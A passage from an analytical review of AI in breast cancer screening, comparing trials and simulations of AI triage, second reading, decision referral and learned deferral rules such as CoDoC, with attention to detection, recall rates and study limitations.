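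After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because the radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI. Some read the cases tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. This was sensible because the old software could enlarge all four images together, which the AI viewer could not do for part of the study, and because marks made in one viewer did not display properly in the other during a conference. But it filled the AI group with easy cases, so Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis.

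They replaced it with a weighted comparison, which gives most weight to cases that a given pair of readers was about equally likely to read with or without AI, after taking the normal tag into account. In the raw data, the AI group had more recalls than the control group, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, but weighting reversed the order. The difference in detection was also smaller before weighting, 6.4 against 6.0.

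Eisemann and colleagues checked the method by applying it to a placebo intervention, which should have no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a remaining bias of several per cent. The detection result would probably hold despite a bias of that size, but the claim that recalls did not rise is less secure.

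More than half of the additional cancers were in situ. The rate of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Without interval cancer figures, PRAIM cannot show how much of the extra detection was useful. Researchers from Vara, which makes the software, co-wrote the paper.

### Routine use in Denmark

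Since November 2021, the Capital Region of Denmark has sent mammograms with low AI scores to a single radiologist. Two radiologists still read those with higher scores, and both can see the AI's marks. If the AI and a single radiologist disagree, the case goes on a consensus list, and a radiologist always decides.

Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared about 60,000 women screened before AI was introduced with about 58,000 screened afterwards. Reads fell by 33.5%. The cancer detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, and the recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%.

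The fall in recalls looks less impressive given Vejborg's figures for earlier years. The region's recall rate was 2.5% in the previous screening round, so it was unusually high just before AI was introduced and returned to normal afterwards. The women screened with AI had also waited longer since their last screening, a median of 993 days instead of 845, which gives tumours more time to grow. That probably explains part of the rise in detection but perhaps not all of it, because detection also rose from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000 among women who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years. In February 2026, Vejborg listed interval cancers as the next thing to examine.

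### AI as the second reader

In the Swedish and Danish workflows, the radiologist knows the AI's score. If AI replaces the second reader, the first reader can judge the images without knowing the score. ScreenTrustCAD also tested this pairing. According to Eisemann and colleagues, AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

The largest British evidence is the simulation in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which used 115,973 past examinations from five NHS services. Using AI as the second reader cut total reading time by about a third, even with the extra arbitration. One reader plus AI flagged 231 cancers that two readers had missed, and missed 40 that two readers had flagged. Most cancers in both groups were invasive or high-grade, so the extra detections were not just harmless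 tumours. The AI also flagged a quarter of the cancers that had later appeared between screenings.

These gains have not yet been shown in practice. When the team ran the software on new cases at two London services, its results did not affect anyone's care. A flag from the AI helps a woman only if the arbitrator agrees with it, and a companion study examines how NHS readers behave as arbitrators.

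Replacing a human reader with AI does not always improve detection. RSNA's *AI as a Second Reader in Mammography* describes a simulation on more than 249,000 mammograms from southern Denmark in which AI replaced the second reader. This saved 48.7% of reads, but sensitivity fell by 1.5%. When AI replaced the first reader instead, the saving was almost the same and detection held steady.

### The EDITH trial

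In November 2026 the NHS began inviting women to EDITH, a trial that compares ordinary double reading with both ways of removing a human read. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites will take part over three years, starting in Cambridge. If a woman opts out before or at her appointment, two people read her images, without AI (University of Warwick information sheet, 2026).

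The trial has three arms, which the registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out:

| Arm | Who reads | What goes to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Two people | Cases where the readers disagree* |
| AI as second reader | One person, then AI | Disagreements between the person and the AI |
| AI triage | AI first, then one person if the score is low or two if it is high | Disagreements, and every case with a very high score |

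(*Some NHS services also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.)

The trial randomly assigns each clinic to one of three arms each day, so every site runs all three. It also randomly assigns one AI product to each site. If the AI cannot read a woman's images, two people read them, but her result still counts towards her clinic's arm for that day. The trial will therefore measure the saving across everyone who attends, including women with implants, whom many studies leave out.

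EDITH compares each AI arm with double reading on two main measures, cancer detection and recalls. The researchers are looking for at least one more cancer detected per 1,000 women, the difference found in MASAI's interim analysis. They will accept at most two more recalls per 1,000. The AI group in MASAI had about one more, so a similar result would be within the limit, but the researchers will also have to rule out a true increase above the limit that looks smaller by chance.

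EDITH's first results will come before all the interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) can be counted. Women in England are screened every three years, and the registry entry gives November 2028 as the end of enrolment, so a full count cannot be ready before late 2031. Until then, EDITH can show how many more cancers AI finds, but not how many of them would have caused harm before the next screening.

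The GEMINI team in Aberdeen compared 17 workflows, but EDITH tests only two, and a person reads every image in both. EDITH's ISRCTN entry also lists a safeguard that at least two people make the final decisions about cancer detection. This can apply only to recalls, because one person can close a normal case in either AI arm.

### The price of one read per case

The main objection to having a person read every image is that it limits how much AI can reduce the reading workload. Double reading takes two reads per woman, so a programme that keeps one of them cannot cut its initial reads by more than half. MASAI's 44% reduction is already close to that limit.

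Critics can also question the value of the remaining reads. In MASAI, radiologists found one cancer for every 5,077 examinations they read with scores of 1 to 7. At 50 examinations an hour, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the PRAIM results as if nobody had read the cases tagged normal. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, barely below the 17.6% in the main analysis, and recalls were 15% lower.

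Cutting the number of reads also frees less time than it seems to. Hovda and colleagues estimated that replacing one of Norway's two readers with AI would save 3.3 full-time posts out of 70.7. Reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of the radiologists' work, and this would drop to 4.5%. On the same assumptions, removing one read from each of England's 2.1 million annual screenings would save about 28 full-time posts. NHS England hopes to free up "hundreds of radiologists and other specialists", but this could mean freeing only a small part of each person's week.

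By the Norwegian figures, even that time saving would disappear if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%, because each recalled woman takes an hour of a radiologist's work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that recalls fell by 20% in Denmark, rose by 13% in a Spanish programme, and changed little in MASAI and PRAIM. The review attributes these differences to how thresholds were chosen and disagreements handled, not to the algorithm.

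But by the same arithmetic, going further would save little more time. If Norway replaced one reader and then also stopped reading the lowest-scoring three-quarters of examinations, roughly the share that scored 1 to 7 in MASAI, the second step would save at most another 3.4% of its radiologists' working time. The saving would probably be smaller, because low-risk cases are quick to read. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for a case with a normal tag and 30 seconds for one with neither a tag nor an alert. Hovda and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of AI may be finding more cancers, and a programme can get that benefit while a person still reads every image.

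The remaining human reader can also use information that the AI may not have. In Denmark, single radiologists found 14 cancers among 53,438 low-scoring examinations, and all 14 were new or had changed since the previous mammogram. The NHS simulation fits this pattern. On women's first screenings, when neither the AI nor the reader has earlier images, the AI found slightly more cancers than the first reader and recalled fewer women (7.1% compared with 11.8%). On later screenings, the AI still found more cancers than the readers, but it also recalled more women.

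Women are also recalled because of symptoms they report, such as a lump. In MASAI, this was the reason for 114 of the 440 recalls among women whose images had a single reader.

Human readers may not keep either advantage. Vara's software already uses earlier images where they exist, and radiologists found only 20 cancers in examinations it had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700 examinations. A routing rule could also send every woman who reports a symptom to a person, whatever her score.

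## The case for letting AI close the cases it is sure of

Supporters would drop the last human read wherever AI is very unlikely to be wrong. They argue that if software can pick out a large group of plainly normal examinations, people could spend the time saved on the difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues expect the workload to grow, because recent guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies.

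The view comes in two versions. The first is rule-out alone. Sossavi and colleagues describe one such rule, which closes every examination that scores 3 or less out of 10 and sends the rest to two readers. The second adds rule-in, so that AI also recalls the women with the highest scores, or at least challenges a reader who wants to clear them. Rule-in gives AI more power, but unlike rule-out alone, it lets the programme find cancers that its readers would have missed.

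### How AI and reader errors combine

Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, work out what happens when AI with a fixed threshold sits in front of a single reader. Under rule-out, a woman gets a recall only if the AI passes her case on and the reader then finds it suspicious. Among women with cancer,

sensitivity with rule-out = P(AI passes the case on **and** the reader recalls).

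This cannot exceed the probability that the reader recalls, so sensitivity can only fall or stay level. A false alarm also needs both of them to be wrong, so specificity can only rise or stay level. Under rule-in, either one is enough to cause a recall:

sensitivity with rule-in = P(AI recalls) + P(reader recalls) − P(both recall).

Now sensitivity can only rise or stay level, and specificity can only fall or stay level.

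The size of each change depends on how much the AI's errors overlap with the reader's. Suppose 10,000 women attend, 80 of them with cancer, and a single reader would recall 64 of the 80 along with 300 healthy women. The AI closes 6,000 cases, including four with cancer. The programme still finds 64 cancers if the reader would have missed those four anyway, but only 60 if the reader would have caught them all. Closing the cases also removes some of the reader's false alarms, about 180 of the 300 if the AI and the reader make unrelated mistakes on healthy women.

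| | Cancers found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 64 | 300 | 80% | 97.0% |
| Rule-out, if the reader would have missed all four cancers | 64 | 120 | 80% | 98.8% |
| Rule-out, if the reader would have caught all four | 60 | 120 | 75% | 98.8% |
| The row above, plus rule-in | 65 | 140 | 81% | 98.6% |

In the last row, AI also recalls 60 women outright. Of these, 35 have cancer, and the reader would have cleared five of them. The other 25 are healthy, and the reader would have cleared 20 of them. The programme now does better than the reader on both measures, even though its rule-out step lost as many cancers as it could.

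Rule-out therefore works best when the AI and the reader miss the same cancers but raise different false alarms, and rule-in works best with the opposite pattern. Mastrianni and colleagues prove this for several standard models of how two sets of scores can be correlated. A programme that uses one AI product for both steps has to compromise, because the overlap that helps one step harms the other.

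The researchers then applied rule-out to stored mammograms. In a Stockholm dataset, the AI and the radiologists agreed fairly closely on the cancers (correlation 0.67) and hardly at all on the healthy women (0.07). Rule-out depends on this pattern. With a threshold that closed half of the healthy cases, sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 percentage points in any breast-density group, and specificity rose by four to seven points.

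An American dataset gave a worse result. The AI was less accurate than the radiologists, and its correlation with them on cancers was only 0.40. When it closed half of the healthy cases, sensitivity fell from 76.3% to 69.7%, while specificity rose from 76.8% to 88.2%. If the AI's errors had been unrelated to the radiologists' errors, sensitivity would have fallen further, to about 65% (85% of 76.3%), because the AI's threshold passed 85% of the cancers on to the radiologists. To predict its loss of sensitivity, a programme therefore needs to know how much the AI's mistakes overlap with those of its own readers, as well as how accurate the AI is.

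The calculation assumes that the reader judges the remaining cases exactly as before. Mastrianni and colleagues think this is unlikely, because radiologists change their thresholds when disease becomes more or less common among the cases they see.

Their third dataset, of 150 Dutch mammograms, is a problem for the whole view. The AI was so much better than the radiologist they chose, who ranked sixth of 12, that every combination of the two did worse than the AI alone. When the gap is that wide, having a person decide the cases the AI is unsure of makes the results worse.

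### Two thresholds and a safety net

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a combination of rule-out and rule-in that they call decision referral. Their AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds divide the scale:

- Below the lower threshold, the AI is confident that the examination is normal and fills in a normal report.
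- Between the thresholds, the AI is not confident, and the radiologist reads the case with no hint of the AI's opinion.
- Above the upper threshold, the AI is confident that the examination is suspicious. The radiologist still reads it without a hint, but a warning appears if the radiologist calls it normal. This is the safety net.

The AI's result is hidden from the radiologist at first to avoid bias. PRAIM, a large German study, later used this kind of normal tag and safety net, but people still read every case.

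Leibig and colleagues tested the idea on stored examinations from the German programme. They chose the thresholds on one set of images, then applied them to 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites whose images had not been used to develop the software. In the table, "97/98" means that the lower threshold was meant to keep 97% of cancers from being closed as normal, and the upper one to leave 98% of healthy women unflagged.

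| | Correctly closed as normal by AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI decides every case | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, 95/99 | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Decision referral, 97/98 (main setting) | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral, 99/95 | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The AI did worse than the average radiologist when it had to decide every case, but the main setting beat the radiologist on both measures. The software was more accurate on the cases where it was confident, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.982 compared with 0.951 overall (1 would be perfect). The 95/99 setting closed nearly three-quarters of examinations and avoided many false alarms, but found no more cancers than the radiologist. The 99/95 setting found the most cancers but raised more false alarms. A cost model can help a programme choose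 between the settings.

These results come from simulations that assume the radiologist accepts every AI suggestion. A pre-filled normal report stands even if the AI missed a cancer, and a warning leads to a recall even if it is false. Leibig and colleagues therefore did not have to guess how radiologists would react, but in PRAIM, radiologists changed their assessment after fewer than half of the safety-net alerts. Some of the alerts they rejected were surely false, so the simulation probably overstates both the extra cancers that a safety net would find and the false alarms.

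The sensitivity figures also count only cancers that double reading found, so 87.2% is the share of those cancers that one radiologist found when reading alone. The other reader had therefore already caught the extra cancers that the safety net found. The study shows that AI could do part of a second reader's job, but it cannot show whether AI finds cancers that both readers miss, or how many interval cancers are among the cases AI closes. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the work and employed several of its authors.

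### Whole programmes

Leibig and colleagues simulated one reader. They pointed out that if both readers used decision referral, and AI closed more than half of the cases for each, the saving would exceed that of replacing one reader outright. A later study that Vara also funded takes up this idea. Fisches and colleagues, in *Strategies for integrating artificial intelligence into mammography screening programmes*, simulated seven strategies on about 1.66 million examinations from Germany, 224,000 from the UK and 23,000 from Sweden. In the programme-level version of decision referral, the AI's confident decisions stand in for both readers. The German results were:

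| | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls per 100 | Cut in workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual programme | 6.32 | 4.11 | – |
| AI replaces one reader | 6.49 | 4.01 | 49% |
| Programme-level decision referral | 6.85 | 3.55 | 84% |
| AI replaces both readers | 6.37 | 3.80 | All initial reads |

The last two rows are the best argument for this view over full automation. Having people do the remaining 16% of the work found about one more cancer for every 2,100 women than using AI alone, and also reduced recalls. Automating those last reads would save relatively little work and lose most of the gain.

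The gain was less certain in the UK data. Programme-level decision referral cut the work by 81% and found 8.59 cancers per 1,000, against 8.19 in the actual programme. The 95% interval for the higher rate ran from 8.12 to 9.06, so the difference could be due to chance. A version that deferred uncertain cases to a single reader found 8.28 per 1,000 with 95% less work. On the small Swedish dataset, the programme-level version found 17.7% more cancers with 92% less reading.

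Rule-out alone, which can never find another cancer, was the only one of the seven strategies that showed no potential to improve screening results.

A simulation can show more cancers detected than the actual programme found only by including some that were diagnosed later. If the AI flagged a woman whose cancer appeared after a normal result, the simulation counts that as an early detection. This assumes that follow-up tests would have found the tumour at the time, which is likely for some of these women and doubtful for others.

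Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, used another company's software on 249,402 stored Danish examinations. They compared AI as the first reader, as the second reader, and as a triage tool that replaces both readers for examinations with the lowest and highest scores. Each arrangement removed about half of the reads, so the comparison mainly tests where AI should go in the workflow. Sensitivity fell only when AI replaced the second reader. Elhakim and colleagues had expected this because the region's second readers were more experienced and more accurate.

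Triage gave the best results. AI closed the examinations that scored below 3.36 out of 100 and recalled women whose examinations scored above about 95. The two original readers decided the remaining half. Sensitivity rose by 1.3 percentage points, which meant detecting about 27 more cancers across the whole dataset. The share of cases in arbitration fell by 0.9 points, whereas it rose by 1.0 points with AI as the first reader and 1.2 with AI as the second. Replacing one reader with AI creates new disagreements with the other reader, but triage avoids these because AI and the readers decide separate cases.

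Although overall sensitivity rose, some women would have been worse off. In all three arrangements, AI missed some cancers that the radiologists had found, while flagging others that had later appeared between screenings. Elhakim and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same data they used for testing, which tends to make the AI look more accurate than it is. Danish guidelines also did not allow a programme to replace both readers.

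### Certainty as a separate measure

All of these rules treat an extreme score as a confident one, but neural networks often give extreme scores to cases they get wrong. A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom at Radboud University Medical Center therefore built an AI system that reports its uncertainty separately. The team tested it on 41,469 examinations from the screening programme in Utrecht, using half of the data to choose thresholds and the other half to measure the results (RSNA, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, 2025).

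The system produces a probability of cancer and an estimate of how uncertain that probability is. If the uncertainty is above a set limit, two radiologists read the case, whatever the probability of cancer. If it is below the limit, the system closes the case or recalls the woman based on the probability alone. Of the eight measures of uncertainty the team tried, the best was the entropy of the score for the most suspicious region of the image, which is highest when that score is near 0.5 and lowest near 0 or 1.

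The AI was certain about 38% of the examinations, so human reading fell by the same share. The hybrid strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and both recalled about 24 per 1,000. The AI would have made 19% of the hybrid strategy's recalls without a human reader. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.96 on the cases where it was certain and 0.87 on the rest. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, and so to have two human readers.

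If the AI had closed the cases it was sure of, it would have missed only one cancer that double reading had found, an in situ cancer in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had also called her images normal, and she went to arbitration only because the second reader was suspicious. But the test half of the data contained only about 180 cancers, including those found between screenings, which is too few to rule out a modest loss in cancer detection.

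*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, a trade summary of the study, also reports that if AI had decided every case and found as many cancers as double reading, it would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice as many as double reading did. According to the summary, if the programme had ignored uncertainty, closed the cases with the lowest scores and sent the rest to double reading, radiologists would still have had to read 91.1% of examinations to keep detection and recalls at their usual levels.

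Some of the gap between 91.1% and 61.9% may come from rule-in rather than from the uncertainty measure, although the summary presents this second comparison as evidence for measuring uncertainty. The alternative only let AI rule cases out, while the hybrid strategy also let it recall women. Ruling cases out can never add a detected cancer, so a programme that insists on keeping its detection rate can close very few cases that way.

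Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests it might be more acceptable if radiologists reviewed the uncertain cases and every recall that AI proposes. Women whose cases AI closed would still not have their mammograms read by a radiologist.

### A trial with new patients

The German, UK, Swedish, Danish and Dutch results above, and the calculations of Mastrianni and colleagues, are all simulations on old images. A Spanish trial, reported by Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, came closer to real use. It enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and applied two strategies to their examinations in parallel. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, AI excluded the low-risk cases and radiologists read the rest with its support.

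Under the AI strategy, radiologists read about a third of the examinations. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. The extra cancers cannot have come from the rule-out step, so they must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with the AI's help. The trial therefore does not isolate the effect of closing cases.

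The benefit also varied with the type of image. Elías-Cabot and colleagues found that with digital mammograms, cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points, or about eight extra recalls for each extra cancer. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture from X-rays taken at several angles, neither changed much. Work fell by similar amounts for both, 62.1% and 65.5%. Double reading ran alongside, so the trial could test the AI strategy without leaving any woman's result to AI alone.

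### Which cases to delegate

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, argue that a confidence score is not enough to decide which cases AI may handle alone. They criticise decision referral for relying on the score and ignoring the patient's circumstances. They propose using delegation criteria to assign each case to AI alone, to a clinician alone, or to a clinician who can see the AI's prediction and the reasons for it.

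They list six factors that developers and clinicians should consider when they write the criteria, and apply them to COBIx, an AI tool that examines tissue samples from the large bowel:

| Factor | Question | Use with bowel samples |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Which images and patients can the AI handle? | It accepts only adult colon and rectal samples with a standard stain |
| Clinical context | Does anything matter that the AI cannot see? | A transplant patient's sample goes to a pathologist, because the AI has not learned to recognise a rare complication |
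| Criticality | How much harm would a wrong answer do? | Even a small area of possible cancer goes to a pathologist |
| AI confidence | Does the score match how often the AI is right? | A pathologist reads uncertain cases and may ask for the AI's prediction |
| AI failure modes | Which cases does the AI tend to get wrong? | If it struggles with a particular infection, any suspicion of that infection sends the sample to a pathologist |
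| Human failure modes | Where do people tend to go wrong? | Not used, because pathologists' errors follow no clear pattern |

COBIx may issue a result without a pathologist only if it is confident that the sample is normal and the doctor who took it also saw nothing abnormal through the endoscope. If the doctor saw something abnormal, a pathologist examines the sample, however confident the AI is. Confident abnormal results also go to a pathologist, so the scheme allows automatic rule-out but not automatic rule-in. Jia and colleagues propose this scheme but report no trial of it.

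The criteria would be harder to apply to breast screening. The endoscopy provides a second source of evidence, but for a woman without symptoms, the images are usually the only evidence. Sending the cases of women with lumps or implants to a human reader would not confirm that the other women's low scores are right. Statistical methods can set a likely upper limit on the number of cancers in a group of unread cases, but not on the risk to a particular woman in that group.

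Jia and colleagues note that the cases AI closes are likely to be quick ones. They also warn that clinicians learn on simple cases first. If AI takes most of the normal cases, trainees may see too few to learn what normal looks like, and clinicians who mostly see disease may begin to diagnose it in healthy people.

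## The case for learning from data who should decide each case

An AI system may have low confidence on a mammogram that a radiologist would find just as hard. Sending it to the radiologist takes up the radiologist's time without improving the decision. On another mammogram, the AI may have fairly high confidence, but a radiologist would be more likely to get it right. Decision referral uses two fixed thresholds to sort cases by the AI's confidence alone, so it cannot identify either kind of case. Supporters of learned deferral want a rule that compares the AI with the available reader on each case.

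### The gain from a human read

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, work out the best possible rule of this kind. Every mistake has a cost, which they call a loss. On any given case the AI has an expected loss, and so does the reader. The gain from a human read is the difference:

gain = expected loss of the AI − expected loss of the reader.

If people have unlimited time, the best rule sends them every case with a gain above zero. If they can take only a share b of the cases, it sends them those with the largest gains, by raising the threshold from zero to a value t just high enough to keep the human share within b. No other rule can do better, because swapping a high-gain case for a low-gain one would increase the total loss without reducing the number of cases people read.

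Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, so that the expected loss is simply the chance of an error. Five cases arrive, and the reader has time for two:

| Case | AI's chance of error | Reader's chance of error | Gain from a human read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

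The best rule sends B and D to the reader, and any threshold from 0.05 up to just under 0.10 would select them. The expected number of errors across the five cases is then 0.74, slightly fewer than the 0.75 expected if the reader takes all five. The AI alone would make an expected 1.09 errors. Sending the two cases with the least certain AI results would select A and B instead, with 0.79 expected errors. Even if the reader had time for all five cases, the best rule would send only A, B and D.

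A programme that considers a missed cancer worse than a false alarm can give missed cancers more weight in the same formula, which may change the ranking.

Okati and colleagues also show that, because readers disagree, basing the reader's column on one "average reader" makes readers look better than they are. Suppose a woman has cancer, coded as 1, and half of the readers score her 1 while the other half score her 0. If the loss is the squared distance from the truth, the readers' expected loss is 0.5. An average reader who scored her 0.5 would have a loss of only 0.25.

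They also show that a model trained to decide every case may not be the best one for a shared workload, because its training involved compromises to suit cases that people will now handle. Screening programmes can seldom act on this, since they usually buy a finished product that they are not allowed to retrain. They also cannot observe the chances in either column of the table, so they have to estimate them from past cases.

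### How CoDoC chooses which scores to defer

The best-known attempt to do this for screening is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed it to sit around any existing AI product without changing it. For breast screening it works like this:

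1. The programme collects past cases with three facts about each: the AI score, the decision of the usual clinical workflow, and the truth, established by a biopsy or follow-up.
2. It fixes the AI's operating point, above which the AI would recall the woman.
3. CoDoC divides the cases into cancers that the readers caught, cancers they missed, healthy women they cleared and healthy women they recalled. It estimates how the AI scores are spread within each group, and smooths the four curves so that a few odd cases do not distort them.
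4. At every score, it calculates whether a human decision would do more good than harm.
5. It defers at the scores where the answer is yes, and lets the AI decide at the rest.

The calculation in step 4 depends on which side of the operating point the score falls. Let w be the weight the programme puts on sensitivity, and 1 − w the weight on specificity. Below the operating point the AI would close the case, so a reader can change the result only by recalling the woman:

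advantage = w × (share of all cancers that have this score and that readers catch) − (1 − w) × (share of all healthy women who have this score and whom readers recall).

Above it the AI would recall her, so a reader can change the result only by clearing her:

advantage = (1 − w) × (share of all healthy women who have this score and whom readers clear) − w × (share of all cancers that have this score and that readers miss).

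Suppose w is one half, and a band of scores just below the operating point contains 4% of all cancers and 6% of healthy women. If readers catch three-quarters of those cancers and recall a tenth of those healthy women, the advantage is half of 3% minus half of 0.6%, or 1.2 percentage points, so CoDoC defers to the readers. Further down the scale, there are almost no cancers to catch, so the false alarms outweigh them and the AI closes the cases.

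CoDoC compares the AI with the typical reader at each score, and handles all women with the same score the same way, so it does not really judge each case separately. Its decisions can still reflect differences between groups of women. In the British data, CoDoC had no information about age but deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI raised many more false alarms than the readers did.

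### Breast screening results

Dvijotham and colleagues developed the British version on 60,755 past cases, including 1,198 cancers, and tested it on 25,856 other women, of whom 414 had cancer. Follow-up lasted 39 months and so took in the next screening round, which lowers every sensitivity in the table:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
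| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to double reading, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to double reading, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to the first reader, set to favour specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The setting that favours specificity, with deferral to double reading, is the most convincing. It had higher sensitivity and specificity than double reading alone, although the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. Recalls would have fallen from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human reads from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

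The setting that favours sensitivity is harder to recommend. It would have found about 14 more of the 414 cancers but also caused about 250 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its specificity as non-inferior to that of double reading, but they used a margin of five percentage points. Double reading gave false alarms to 3.9% of healthy women, so a rule could have more than doubled that rate and still counted as non-inferior.

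They also write that CoDoC was more accurate than double reading when it deferred to a single reader and used only 15% of that reader's usual workload. Their figures do not clearly support this, because that version had slightly better specificity than double reading but 3.2 points lower sensitivity, or about 13 missed cancers.

In a New York dataset, CoDoC used a different AI product and deferred to the single radiologist who reads each case there. Sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9%, and human reads fell by 53%. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers. The study also counted only cancers confirmed by biopsy within 120 days, and women cleared by the radiologist would seldom have had a biopsy that soon. This makes radiologists look more accurate than they are, so a rule that learns from such data will defer to them too often.

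CoDoC can adapt to a new site with little data. Dvijotham and colleagues tuned it on 40 cases at another American centre, whose patients the AI had not been trained on, and report that it was more accurate there than either the AI or the radiologists. CoDoC also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British reader whose decisions it had not seen.

These are all simulations on stored images, and they reuse the readers' original decisions for the deferred cases. Google funded the study and employed most of its authors.

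### When deferral has nothing to add

The tuberculosis results show a limit of this approach. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people who attended three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half for training and half for testing. Everyone had also had an Xpert test, which detects the bacteria's genetic material in sputum. The researchers used CoDoC to determine whether the AI or a radiologist should decide who needed that test. They tested five commercial AI products, all of which were more accurate than the radiologists.

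With three of the products, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone, and a radiologist read one in every three or four cases. With the two most accurate products, it gave no significant gain. Specificity rose by nearly three points, but sensitivity fell by about one, and a programme could make that trade by moving the AI's threshold instead.

The researchers then tested whether a more complex rule could have succeeded. They allowed up to ten separate bands of deferred scores and fitted the rule to the same cases they used to test it. Even with this unfair advantage, results for the two products barely improved. For these products, the AI score did not indicate when a radiologist's judgement would help.

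A rule that used more than the score might still have found such cases. But any programme can run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system. If the rule fails even when trained on the test cases, there is no point in collecting more data for it.

In the British data, when Dvijotham and colleagues had plenty of cases to learn from, CoDoC gave nearly the same results as a plain search for the two best thresholds. Its smoothing helped only when data were scarce. A national programme with millions of stored mammograms may therefore gain little from using CoDoC instead of a plain search, as long as it uses its readers' past decisions to choose the thresholds.

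### Deferral with AI advice

Most deferral rules assign each case to either the AI or the reader. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option, in which the reader decides after seeing the AI's advice. The rule learns when advice helps and when the reader does better without it.

They tested it on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI advice. Different radiologists had read different images, so the team combined their answers into one composite reader. Across 14 possible findings, the AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the composite reader 91.9%, and the composite reader with advice 92.3%. Ordinary deferral was also right 92.0% of the time. Adding the third choice raised accuracy to 97.5%, and a human took part in 38% of the decisions.

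The rule reached that figure even when its only input was the name of the finding, so a table with 14 rows could have replaced it. The table would list, for each finding, whether to rely on the AI, the reader, or the reader with advice. A clinician could easily check this table, but it would not help a breast screening programme, because the programme looks for one disease and its table would have only one row.

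Sun and colleagues found the same ranking in two larger chest X-ray datasets. The datasets included real readings made without AI advice, but the team had to simulate the AI's answers and the readings made with advice.

### Choosing among several readers

A programme may also want to decide which person gets a case. *MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a system that chooses among the AI and 12 experts in glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. One part of the system decides whether to defer a case, and another picks from the available experts. Training also discourages the system from sending every case to the best expert. The busiest expert received 25% of the deferred cases, compared with 88% under one rival method.

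On 899 test images, accuracy rose from 75.5% with the AI alone to 96.0% with 44% of cases deferred. Most of the gain came from healthy eyes that the AI had wrongly flagged, but sensitivity fell from 93.2% to 88.7%. In CHAKSU, the only one of the three datasets with real decisions by experts, sensitivity fell further, from 92.2% to 84.3%. This is partly because Zhan counted a missed case of glaucoma as only a third worse than a false alarm. A screening programme would probably give missed cases much more weight, and would get a different rule.

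### Tired readers

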